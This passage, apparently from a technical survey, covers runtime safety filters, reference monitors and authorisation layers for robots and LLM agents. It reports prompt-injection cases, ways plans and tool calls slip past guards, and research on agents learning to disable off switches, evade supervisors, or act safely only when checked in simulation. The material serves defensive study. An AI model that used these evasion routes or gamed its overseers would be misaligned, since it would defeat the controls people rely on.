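To prove safety, suppose the state is in $R$ now. If the monitor passes the command, the next state is in $R$ because the monitor has just checked that. If the fallback controller acts, the next state is in $R$ because the engineers chose $R$ to be invariant under that controller. The system therefore never leaves $R$, whatever the untrusted controller commands. In the braking example, the fallback is full braking and $R$ is the set of states with $d \ge v^2/4$.

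A fallback controller can cause harm even if it eventually brings the system back to normal. Jäger and colleagues point out that a robot can swing from side to side and hit an obstacle before it settles stably onto its path. Engineers must therefore remove from $R$ every state from which recovery would cause harm.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for robots that use large pretrained models. In this design, the models help the robot perceive and plan but never control it directly.

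### Control barrier functions

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to another. A control barrier function allows a more gradual correction. It assigns each state a number $h$ that is positive inside an invariant set and zero at its edge, the opposite sign from the barriers for switching skills. The filter requires that

$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter selects the one closest to the planner's request.

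For the robot, engineers can use $h = d - v^2/4$. Let $u$ be its acceleration, so that braking makes $u$ negative. The condition then becomes

$u \le -2 + \frac{2\alpha h}{v}$

At 1 metre from the wall and 1 m/s, $h$ is 0.75. If $\alpha = 1$, the robot must already brake at at least 0.5 m/s², although a perfect filter would not yet intervene because the robot could still stop within 0.25 metres. If $\alpha = 4$, the filter allows any acceleration up to 4 m/s². A small $\alpha$ therefore gives a smoother ride but interferes with the planner earlier. Full braking at 2 m/s² satisfies the condition in every state where $h$ is at least zero, so the filter always has a valid command available.

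Not every plausible rule has this property. Suppose engineers limited the robot's speed, in metres per second, to twice its distance from the wall in metres. At 1 metre it could travel at 2 m/s, but to keep obeying the rule it would have to brake at 4 m/s², twice what its brakes can deliver. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) list this among the weaknesses of barrier filters, because physical limits on commands can leave no command that satisfies the filter's condition. They add that finding a valid barrier for a complex system remains an open problem, and that a filter can wear out the motors by switching on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe region.

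### Shields built from logical rules

Some rules concern events rather than distances. For example, a hospital might require the robot to disinfect itself after visiting an isolation ward and before entering any other ward. A shield enforces such rules by removing actions from the planner's options. It uses an automaton, a small state machine that here only needs to track whether the robot has visited the isolation ward since it was last disinfected. If it has, the shield blocks every action that would take the robot into another ward.

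A shield must also look ahead. Suppose a robot has enough charge for four moves between rooms and its charger is three moves away. If it moves one room further away, it will have charge for three moves but need four to get back. That state is irrecoverable, even though the battery isn't empty.

Engineers can find such states by working backwards. They first mark every state that breaks a rule. They then mark every state from which no action is certain to avoid the marked ones, and repeat this second step until there is nothing left to mark. The unmarked states form an invariant set. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system inside this set, which gives a worst-case guarantee, as Simplex does. The method requires a complete list of the relevant conditions and of how each action can change them.

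Somebody also has to write the rules that a filter enforces. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) describes, among other systems, SELP, which has a language model translate the user's command into a logical formula several times and keeps the version that most translations agree on. SELP then blocks any action that would make the formula impossible to satisfy. This ensures that the plan matches the command, but a dangerous command will produce a dangerous formula.

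### What the guarantee assumes

All these designs assume that every command passes through the filter and that the system starts in a recoverable state. The braking example depends on four further assumptions.

The model must be correct. If a wet floor reduces braking to 1.5 m/s², a robot travelling at the permitted 1.6 m/s needs 1.01 metres to stop. The wall is only 0.8 metres away, so the robot hits it at 0.8 m/s.

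The sensor's error must never exceed the stated 0.2 metres. A sensor that is usually accurate to a centimetre can still cause a collision if it fails to detect the wall once. A filter can also cause harm by acting on a false reading, as faulty sensors on aircraft have shown.

The filter must act on time. If the robot sometimes takes 0.3 seconds to start braking instead of 0.1, the safe speed falls from 1.6 to 1.28 m/s. A filter that makes complicated calculations may be more accurate on average but less safe if it occasionally finishes late.

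The fallback must always be available. If the brakes need power, a planner could disable them by running down the battery, so a state can count as recoverable only if the battery holds a minimum charge. Stopping must also be safe. For example, a robot that avoids a collision by stopping in a doorway during an evacuation blocks the exit.

### Simplex under injected faults

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tested Simplex on a wheeled rover that a neural network drove down a corridor. A laser scanner measured distances ten times a second. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person gave permission to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that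 doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor reduced the excessive ones and the rover finished the course.

The team set the braking distances by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. They checked the forward distances at close to the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s, but kept the side zones smaller because the corridor was only about 2 metres wide and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They justified the smaller zones by noting that the network could not request more than 1 m/s. The side protection therefore depended on a limit in the untrusted controller, and the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover did not crash, but a worst-case argument no longer supported its safety at the sides.

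Their other test, on an inverted pendulum, omitted a step that the proof relies on. The monitor checked the current state instead of predicting the next one, so a single bad command could in principle have pushed the pendulum beyond recovery before the fallback controller took over. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which never occurred in their experiments. They skipped the prediction because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. Their results support a claim about the network they tested, but not a worst-case guarantee.

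Jäger and colleagues kept the prediction step and measured how far ahead it had to predict. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They injected faults that reversed its steering, and the monitor had to switch control to a verified path-following controller. In 4,000 simulated runs using the same equations as the proof, the monitor predicted one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from its path. On the real robot, the same setting failed badly. The table totals the results for three fallback arrangements on three circular tracks.

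| Prediction time | Fallback interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The proof was correct for the model, but the model left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors. Predicting further ahead made the monitor switch earlier, leaving a margin for those effects. Since the team chose the longer prediction time by experiment, the guarantee for the real robot is partly statistical. If the 70 interventions were independent, observing no violations implies a failure rate below about 4% with 95% confidence.

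All three violations at 0.5 seconds occurred when the monitor could choose between two fallback controllers, a slower one that could recover from more states and a faster one. Neither controller had any violations when used alone, in 86 interventions altogether. Jäger and colleagues found that the violations followed switches directly to the faster controller. The problem of running safe skills in an unsafe order can therefore also occur inside the safety layer.

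The team then tried a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds. In three runs on an urban track, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres, and the fallback controller intervened briefly about once per run. The monitor took 0.03 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds. It is fast because most of the work happens beforehand, when each fallback controller is certified, which took about 100 minutes per controller.

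### Looking ahead in a simulator

Robot arms that handle objects are harder to protect than robots following a path, because the filter has to predict what the objects will do. The November 2026 study *Detecting Is Not Choosing* used an exact copy of the simulated world to make these predictions. It counted a run as unsafe if the robot knocked another object by more than 5 millimetres, pressed with more than 200 newtons, struck itself or tilted a carried object too far. The filter simulated the next half-second of the policy's plan. If it predicted a violation, it simulated 15 alternatives from the same policy and selected the one with the fewest violations. If all of them were unsafe, it also tried two fallback movements that lifted the gripper away from the objects.

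The gains of 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points depended partly on the tasks, and a single coffee-mug task accounted for most of the largest gain. Even with exact predictions, some runs remained unsafe. A filter that looks only half a second ahead can let the robot enter a state from which neither the policy nor the two fallback movements can recover.

In one set of tasks, at 43% of the decisions where the policy's original plan was unsafe, all 64 of its alternatives were unsafe too. Simply trying the fallback movements whenever the original plan looked unsafe came within 0.8 and 3.5 percentage points of the full filter's safety rate on two sets of tasks, though it completed somewhat fewer tasks on one of them. A safety layer therefore needs its own actions, because the planner may not suggest a safe one.

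A real robot has to estimate where objects are from camera images. When the filter used a neural network's estimates, its gain was 6.5 points smaller than with random errors of about the same median size. The network's median error on objects the robot was not meant to move was only 0.56 millimetres, but one reading in ten was off by more than 3.4 millimetres. Its errors on the objects in the task were larger. At a quarter of all decisions, these errors made it look as if the robot had already broken a constraint, so the filter could not flag a new violation of that constraint. A stronger position estimator, tested on recorded decisions, preserved only 31% of the filter's rescues on one set of tasks and 69% on another. The median error is a poor guide to safety, and the braking limit likewise depends on the sensor's largest error.

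Networks trained to recognise danger could tell dangerous situations from harmless ones, but they were barely better than chance at telling which of several actions in the same situation was safe. The exact simulator could do this, but it took 5 to 8 seconds on average when the original plan was unsafe, and the robot needed a new decision every quarter of a second.

### Guards on plans written by language models

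A motion filter can stop a robot from hitting an oven but not from leaving it on. Plan-level guards check a language model's plan before the robot moves. RoboGuard gives one language model a set of safety rules and a description of the scene. The model translates them into formulas in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until", and an automaton then checks the plan against those formulas.

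The automaton's check is exact, but the rules it enforces may be wrong. Taheri and colleagues found that every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard in their tests did so because the model had generated an incorrect specification. In one case, the user asked the robot to leave an oven running with its door open. The model should have forbidden this, but instead it forbade switching the oven off. In another, the attacker wanted a carbon monoxide detector removed from its socket. The model forbade only switching the detector off and required it to end up on a closet shelf, which made the attacker's goal part of the safety specification.

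Taheri and colleagues' system, RuleGraph, splits an instruction into parts, judges each part in context and discards the harmful ones. It then writes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule and merges the plans until one satisfies all the rules. A separate language model judges each plan without seeing the planner's explanation of why it is safe, so the planner cannot get a bad plan approved by arguing persuasively for it.

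They compared the systems on 70 attacks from RoboGuard's benchmark and on 97 longer instructions of their own, most of which mixed harmless requests with one harmful request. SafePlan, an earlier guard, screens the instruction and then checks the plan against conditions written by a language model.

| System | Harmful plans, 70 attacks | Harmful plans, 97 longer instructions | Longer instructions handled correctly |
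|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 98.6% | 100% | 0% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 83.5% |

RoboGuard and SafePlan did poorly in the last column partly because they accept or reject an instruction as a whole. When attackers could see each system's internal decisions on the 70 attacks, the share of harmful plans rose to 10% for RoboGuard and 8.6% for SafePlan, but stayed at zero for RuleGraph. RuleGraph is clearly better on these tests, but with only 70 attempts, its true failure rate could still be about 4%. Language models also make most of its judgments, so no proof covers every instruction.

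*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, a system that uses the language model only to find hazards. The model looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards in the command, the surroundings and what the system knows about the user. SafeGate matches each hazard to a human-written template, then applies fixed rules to accept the command, reject it or request more information. For an accepted command, the templates supply conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot immediately. The planner cannot restart the task after such a stop.

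On the team's own benchmark, SafeGate accepted none of 100 unsafe commands and 92.8% of safe ones. GPT-4o with a suitable prompt also accepted no unsafe commands, but it accepted only 51.8% of the safe ones. SELP accepted 26% of the unsafe commands and RoboGuard 39%, which is about seven times RoboGuard's failure rate on the 70 attacks in Taheri and colleagues' comparison. Many of Obi and colleagues' tests depend on missing information. For example, a request to bring someone a bottle whose contents are unknown breaks no explicit rule. Each team's system came first on tests that the team had designed or chosen, so the ranking is less informative than the kinds of failure the teams found.

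SafeGate's fixed rules can't act on a hazard that the language model fails to detect. A planner that described a dangerous task in harmless terms might therefore get past SafeGate. Human-written templates prevent the kind of error that reversed the oven rule, but only for hazards that people have anticipated. When SafeGate finds a hazard that has no template, it does not continue until a person adds one.

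### Which harms each filter can express

A filter can prevent only the harms that its description of the world includes.

| Filter | What it checks | Harms it can express | Harms it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier or reachability filter | positions, speeds and similar measurements | collisions, falls, leaving a permitted area | giving medicine to the wrong patient |
| Look-ahead in a simulator | everything the simulator models | excessive force, spills, objects knocked aside | harm after the simulated period |
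| Logical shield | named conditions and the order of events | entering a ward before disinfecting, running out of charge | changes that no sensor reports |
| Guard on plans | the wording of a request or plan, and a description of the scene | fire risks, invasions of privacy, frightening someone | hazards the model overlooks, and errors in carrying out the plan |

*Human-AI Safety* extends the idea of a safety filter to conversation. In its hypothetical example, an assistant's advice could lead a person to put an unsuitable bowl in a microwave. A filter would predict this and change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. To do so reliably, it would need a model of how people respond to what they read, and engineers have no such model as dependable as the equation for stopping distance.

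A robot can use several filters together. In the hospital, a guard could reject a plan to give morphine to a passing nurse, a shield could keep the robot out of the wrong ward, and a barrier filter could prevent collisions on the way. The morphine rule would still be the weakest of the three, because the planner could ask the nurse to carry an unlabelled box, and the guard could reject that request only if it had another way to identify the contents.

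## Closing every other path from the planner to the world

A safety filter protects only the path it sits on. If the hospital robot's braking filter checks commands to the wheels, it has no effect on the arm, and its safety proof no longer holds if a second cable also reaches the wheels. Engineers can easily put the check on the wrong path. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which a robot's language model may refuse a harmful command in words and still produce the program that carries it out, so a check on the model's replies would find nothing wrong.

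The guarantees of safety filters therefore depend on mediation. Computer security researchers have studied this property since the early 1970s.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) considered the harder case of an attacker who is a legitimate user and can run any program. A learning planner is in a similar position because it works inside the system and engineers have to let it issue commands.

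Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what it may do. The monitor must meet three requirements:

- Always invoked: no attempt reaches its target without the check.
- Tamper-proof: the programs under control cannot alter the monitor.
- Small enough to verify: people can analyse and test all of it.

Any program that engineers exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. If engineers can't verify the monitor, they can't know whether it works correctly or always runs.

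Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own area of memory. But when a program needed a device, the operating system operated it on the program's behalf, mostly with that check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself could not count as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify and test teams had already broken into it.

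For the robot, "always invoked" means that the motors accept commands only from the filter. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, add that checks must cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A robot whose motors have power for two seconds before the filter loads fails this requirement. For the software assistant, every tool call must pass through the harness, including retries and calls that one tool makes to another.

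To make the monitor tamper-proof, engineers must store the robot's speed limits and the assistant's list of permitted recipients where the planner cannot change them. Looking only at the planner's direct permissions is not enough, as this small access matrix for the robot shows:

| Program | Speed limits | Update tool | Wheel motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | read | run | no access |
| Update tool | read and write | no access | no access |
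| Driving skill | read | no access | command through the filter |

The planner cannot write the speed limits directly, but it can run the update tool that writes them. Unless that tool checks what it installs, the planner can use it to set any limit. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the same problem with file permissions. To find out whether someone could ever open a file, an engineer must check who can change its permissions, then who can change that, and so on.

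The monitor must be small enough for people to inspect line by line. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that this inspection is necessary because flaws that open an unwanted path rarely show up in normal use. People could inspect a filter that compares a distance with a formula this way, but not a language model that judges plans. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to find harmful steps hidden in household robot plans, such as pouring detergent into a glass and later into a coffee maker. When the models read each plan in one pass, at least 90% of the plans they flagged were harmful, but three of them, including Llama 3.3 70B, missed a large share of the harmful plans. A judge like this can be a useful extra check, but it cannot serve as the reference monitor.

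### Paths around the filter

The planner may have outputs that nobody listed as skills, such as a status screen, a wireless link or a log that another program reads. Engineers can run the planner in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a few approved connections. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend refusing access unless there is a reason to permit it, so that an output the engineers forgot about stays closed. But an approved output can still carry information it shouldn't. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider an assistant that analyses a company database by running code in a sandbox. The sandbox can protect the company's other systems, but private data can still leak through the answers and charts the assistant is meant to deliver.

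Skills also rely on data, so even a driving skill that works perfectly will go wrong if the planner can edit its map or its estimate of the robot's position. Engineers can give the planner read-only access to such data and have the safety filter use its own sensors. The planner can still change what those sensors detect by moving the robot, as it did when it drove the robot into the curtains.

The planner must not be able to change a skill's code or, if the skill is a neural network, its weights. Read-only storage prevents direct changes. Engineers can require each update to carry a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The signature proves who approved the update but doesn't show that the update is safe. If a skill keeps learning from the robot's experience, the planner also influences its weights by choosing what the robot experiences,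 so engineers have to freeze the skill and certify each new version before using it.

Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, open another path. If the assistant's planner can read the password to the company's mail account, it may be able to send mail without the message tool. The tool should hold the password and never reveal it to the planner, and the password should work only for the tasks that need it. Even then, a request from the planner could cause the tool to misuse its authority to send mail.

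Shared memory can carry a planner's influence into other programs or into its own later sessions. If a planner writes "the manager has approved all refunds" in a shared note, an agent that reads it next week may mistake it for a genuine approval. Saltzer and Schroeder advise sharing as few mechanisms as possible, because each one may carry information between users. Keeping memories separate follows that advice, and a person can review whatever the agents still need to share, though the reviewer may not be able to tell that a plausible note is false.

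### The confused deputy

People and other programs can also act for the planner, using permissions that it doesn't have. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a program that did this for a user at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The program was a compiler, which translates code, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its statistics and the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write there.

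Every check had run. The compiler acted as the user's deputy but also had its own authority, and it could not state which one it was using for each file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory. Tymshare let programs switch between two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that identify a file and give permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the user would pass the compiler another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

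The assistant's message tool could also be a confused deputy if it uses the company's full mail permissions for every caller. With capabilities, a user who asks for a reply to a supplier would give the assistant a token that works only for that conversation. The hospital's lift could work similarly, taking the robot to the pharmacy floor only if the robot's current errand includes permission to go there.

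Least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, means giving each program and user only the permissions their job requires. This limits the harm from mistakes and attacks, and leaves fewer programs to inspect when something goes wrong. But a job may require dangerous permissions. For example, an assistant that prepares salary letters must be able to read salaries. The company can at least grant that access only for the duration of the task.

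Engineers cannot restrict a nurse's authority with software tokens in the same way. Her badge may open doors that stay closed to the robot, so the robot can achieve more by asking her than by using any of its own skills. The hospital could require two people to open the drug cabinet, which Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege, so that deceiving one person would not be enough. But human approval is a weaker safeguard when there are many requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that non-experts may not understand the computer commands they are asked to confirm.

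### One skill that can do everything

A short menu of skills restricts the planner only if every skill on it is limited. Let $E(k)$ be the set of effects that the planner can produce with skill $k$ by choosing its settings. With a menu $K$, the planner can produce at least

$\bigcup_{k \in K} E(k)$

and possibly more by combining skills. Suppose the assistant's menu contains "read a file", "send a message" and "run any program". If the third skill can use all the files and network connections that the other two can, then removing those two takes nothing away from the planner. Rules that apply only to the message tool are equally useless, because a program can send messages too.

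Anderson made this distinction in 1972. A system that only answered database queries could be made secure on existing computers if it checked every use of the data and users could not turn queries into general programming. Its builders also had to be trustworthy, since a builder could hide a way around the checks. Anderson considered the computers of the time impossible to certify if users could write their own programs.

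Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare designs for an assistant that finds and organises a user's files. In one design, the language model has a shell, a tool that runs almost any command on the computer. The model can then in principle do every task they consider, but it might delete many files by accident, and instructions hidden in a file could make it run harmful code. Allowing fewer commands doesn't necessarily make the assistant safe, because the model could still use ordinary commands for finding and moving files to put private documents in a public folder.

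If the assistant needs to run code, the menu no longer limits the planner, so engineers have to rely on the sandbox. Every file and network connection the sandbox allows is in effect another skill that needs a certificate.

General-purpose skills are not always labelled as such. The frozen humanoid controller that Swaminathan and colleagues steered through a shutter was nearly general-purpose, although its only input was a latent command. A message tool is general-purpose if it can reach another agent that runs any code it receives.

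### Choosing only from fixed actions

In what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern, a language model only translates a request into one or more actions from a fixed list. For example, a shop's chatbot could fetch a link to the customer's last order, or point the customer to the page for changing a password or payment details. The results of an action never go back to the model.

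The language model never receives the contents of files, web pages or tool results, so an attacker cannot affect its choices by planting instructions there. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

The assistant also cannot do any task in which the next step depends on what it has just found. It could not sort a folder of downloads by reading them, or identify songs and rename the files to match. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that for the file assistant, the pattern shifts most of the work to the people who design the commands and loses most of the benefit of using a language model. A customer service chatbot may also refuse a reasonable request that nobody thought to include. The researchers apply the pattern to only two of their ten example applications.

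A less strict pattern fixes the list of tool calls before the model receives any results, much as CaMeL does. If the plan is to read a calendar and email the day's schedule to the user's boss, text planted in the calendar cannot add a tool call, but it can still change the email's contents.

The planner still chooses the actions, so protection from planted text is not a worst-case guarantee. Such a guarantee would also require every action on the list to be acceptable for that user at any time, in any order and any number of times. Showing the password page meets this standard, but cancelling an order meets it only if something outside the planner confirms that the customer asked for it.

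### The harness as a checkpoint

An assistant that reads documents and acts on them needs a check on each tool call. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, place this check in the harness, which they call "the natural enforcement point" because the model's actions pass through it on their way to the computer. AGATE uses fixed rules, not a language model, to check whether the company or user has authorised the call and whether the data in the call may go to its destination.

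Each approval covers one exact call, so the planner needs a new one if it changes the recipient. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses. Text in a document or a saved note cannot grant permission. In one test, a file contained a false statement that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. AGATE blocked the refund call, with no tools authorised in advance. If the company had authorised the refund tool in general, the call would have passed the authorisation check, and only the data check could have stopped it.

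AGATE also protects saved memory. When an agent uses the ordinary write or edit tools to change a protected memory file, AGATE stores the change as a draft until a person approves it. A shell command could make the same change without using those tools, so shell commands need a separate check.

How well AGATE meets Anderson's "always invoked" requirement depends on the harness. Zhang and colleagues connected it to three. In DeepSeek Harness it could block a call, but the connection they tested in OpenCode only recorded what happened. Even a harness that can block calls monitors only the calls themselves. If a tool starts another program or contacts a remote service, the harness can't monitor what that program or service does. In one deployment of the third harness, OpenClaw, an effect occurred about 25 seconds after a tool had finished, and the monitoring recorded no event for it. Operating-system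 limits can restrict what a program started by a tool does on the same computer, but they can't control a remote service.

Closing one path may also make others more important. After engineers restricted the tools that run commands in an OpenClaw deployment, the number of attack sequences that succeeded through reading tools rose from 3 to 8. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the same attacks before and after, so the increase does not measure how often attacks shifted from one path to another. It is still a good reason to retest the remaining paths after each change.

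AGATE's data check was incomplete and raised false alarms. It blocked one request to a simulated tool that permanently deletes email, but missed a later request with different wording. It also blocked at least one step in 6 of 11 harmless file tasks. Five of the eight blocked steps only reused content from a file for a legitimate purpose. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of these tasks failed as a result.

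### Separating authority from planning

A robot can stay within every physical limit and still do something that nobody authorised. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that must take a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera captures a notice saying that the station is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103, so the planner changes the destination. A collision filter would not block the change, because the route to Station 103 is just as safe.

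In AuthGuard-R, an operator first signs a mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places, numerical limits and times. The planner decides how to carry out the mission but cannot change it. Each action must then pass two separate checks:

$\mathrm{Exec}(s,a,t) = G_A(s,a,t) \wedge G_S(s,a)$

$G_A$ checks whether the signed mission permits action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, and $G_S$ checks whether the action is physically safe. The robot acts only if both checks pass.

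AuthGuard-R also records where each piece of information came from and limits what that source can change. Text from the camera can describe the corridor but cannot change the destination. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator can sign a new mission.

Chepuri and Srivastava wrote 11 unauthorised but physically safe actions, and the safety check alone accepted all of them. With both checks, the system rejected all 11 and still accepted seven legitimate actions. They then exposed two language models to false instructions in 240 trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109. The purpose of keeping authority outside the planner is to block such actions however easily an attacker can mislead the planner.

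These tests checked proposed actions without a moving robot or a full simulator. They also showed that one mission lacked the condition that the robot return to base only when its battery was low, so AuthGuard-R accepted an unnecessary return. This was misuse rather than bypass, and adding the condition fixed it.

AuthGuard-R's core has about 1,800 lines of code, few enough for people to realistically inspect. But the guarantee also depends on the parts that translate the planner's output into standard actions, keep the time and estimate the robot's position. If the position estimate is wrong, the robot could receive permission for an action in Room 101 while standing in Room 103. The proofs don't cover commands that enter after the check, so the motor controller must refuse any command that bypasses it.

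### The software assistant, path by path

Suppose a company's assistant has tools for reading files and sending messages and can keep notes between sessions, but has no tool that runs code. The table shows one way to protect each path. It uses the secrecy labels from the data-tracking systems for tool sequences.

| Path | Who can write to it | What checks it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message tool | the planner, which supplies the recipient and text | the harness checks the recipient against the user's request and the text against its secrecy labels | secrets that lose their labels, and harmful messages to permitted recipients |
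| Files the assistant reads | anyone with permission to edit them | the harness opens only the folders that the task needs | false information or planted instructions in a permitted file |
| Reply to the user | the planner | the display shows plain text and loads nothing from the internet | bad advice that the user follows |
| Permission list and harness code | the company's administrators | signed updates, stored outside the assistant's workspace | a mistaken rule, or one that permits too much |
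| Mail password | the company's administrators | only the message tool can read it | a flaw in the tool that lets a caller misuse its authority |
| Saved notes | the planner, in draft form | a person approves each draft | a false note that the person fails to notice |
| Programs and services that the tools start | the tools, using settings from the planner | the operating system limits access to files and the network | delayed effects, and actions by remote services |
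| Colleagues and other agents | the planner, through permitted messages | their own permissions, and a second approval for sensitive actions | a convincing request to people who have the authority to grant it |

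## How a learning planner responds to being constrained

A planner that keeps learning adapts to whatever affects its reward, including the filters and supervisors that block its commands. If a filter slows the hospital robot near beds, the planner might learn to take another corridor, to send dangerous commands that the filter does not detect, or to drive where the filter's sensor works badly. It might also learn nothing about the filter. The outcome depends on the learning algorithm, on how good the filter is, and on whether the engineers record the action the planner proposed or the one the robot carried out.

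### When the robot does something else

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the Markov decision process to cover this situation. In an ordinary MDP, the agent carries out whatever action its policy picks. A modified-action Markov decision process adds a function

$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$

which gives the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. If nothing interferes, this is simply $\pi(a \mid s)$. A filter that forbids an action sets its probability to zero. The function may depend on the whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who looks at what the planner would do elsewhere before letting it act here.

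Modifications can create two incentives. An adversarial state incentive is a reason to steer the world towards states where the modifications constrain the agent less, for example by disabling an off switch or moving out of a supervisor's sight. An adversarial policy incentive is a reason to shape the policy so that it does not trigger the modification in the current state. For example, a planner might send commands just below a filter's threshold, or training might produce a neural network whose inner workings only look harmless to an inspector. Either incentive can arise whenever avoiding the modification would increase the reward.

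### Why some algorithms ignore the lower layer

Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and $s'$ is the next state. In Langlois and Everitt's version, $a$ is the action that the agent actually executed. If a filter replaces "drive fast" with "brake", the result changes the estimate for braking and leaves the estimate for driving fast alone. The maximum also covers every action in the next state, including those that the filter would block. Q-learning therefore converges to the policy that would be best if nobody modified its actions, and it has neither incentive.

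This proof requires training to execute every action in every state again and again. A filter that always blocks an action violates this condition, so the estimate for that action never changes from its initial value.

The result extends earlier work on safe interruptibility. An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change what it finally learns to do. Langlois and Everitt report that Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that Q-learning is safely interruptible, but that a related algorithm, Sarsa, is not unless modified.

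Sarsa replaces the maximum in the formula with the value of one particular next action. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy would pick next and, like Q-learning, ignores modifications. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent actually executes next, so its estimates include future interventions but not one in the present state, which leaves it with only the state incentive.

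Evolution strategies maximise reward directly. They run slightly different policies for whole episodes and keep the changes that raised the total reward. They don't track which action caused which reward, so a policy that gets around a filter counts as an improvement if it scores higher.

### A supervisor who checks in simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a small problem with a badly designed reward. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other place. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward:

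| | Complete | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all of its 100 training runs. The expected returns follow from the rewards and the 90/10 split.

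| Policy | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | tries to exploit, aborted | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | tries to exploit, aborted | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
| Honest completion | reality | complete | complete | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | complete | exploit | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 |

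Q-learning does badly because its estimates leave out the supervisor. During training the agent sometimes picks random actions, so about 7% of the supervisor's checks find nothing wrong. The agent can then exploit the flaw in reality and receive 3. The aborted attempts only lower the estimate for aborting. Q-learning therefore estimates that choosing reality is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and keeps choosing it even though the actual return is −2.6.

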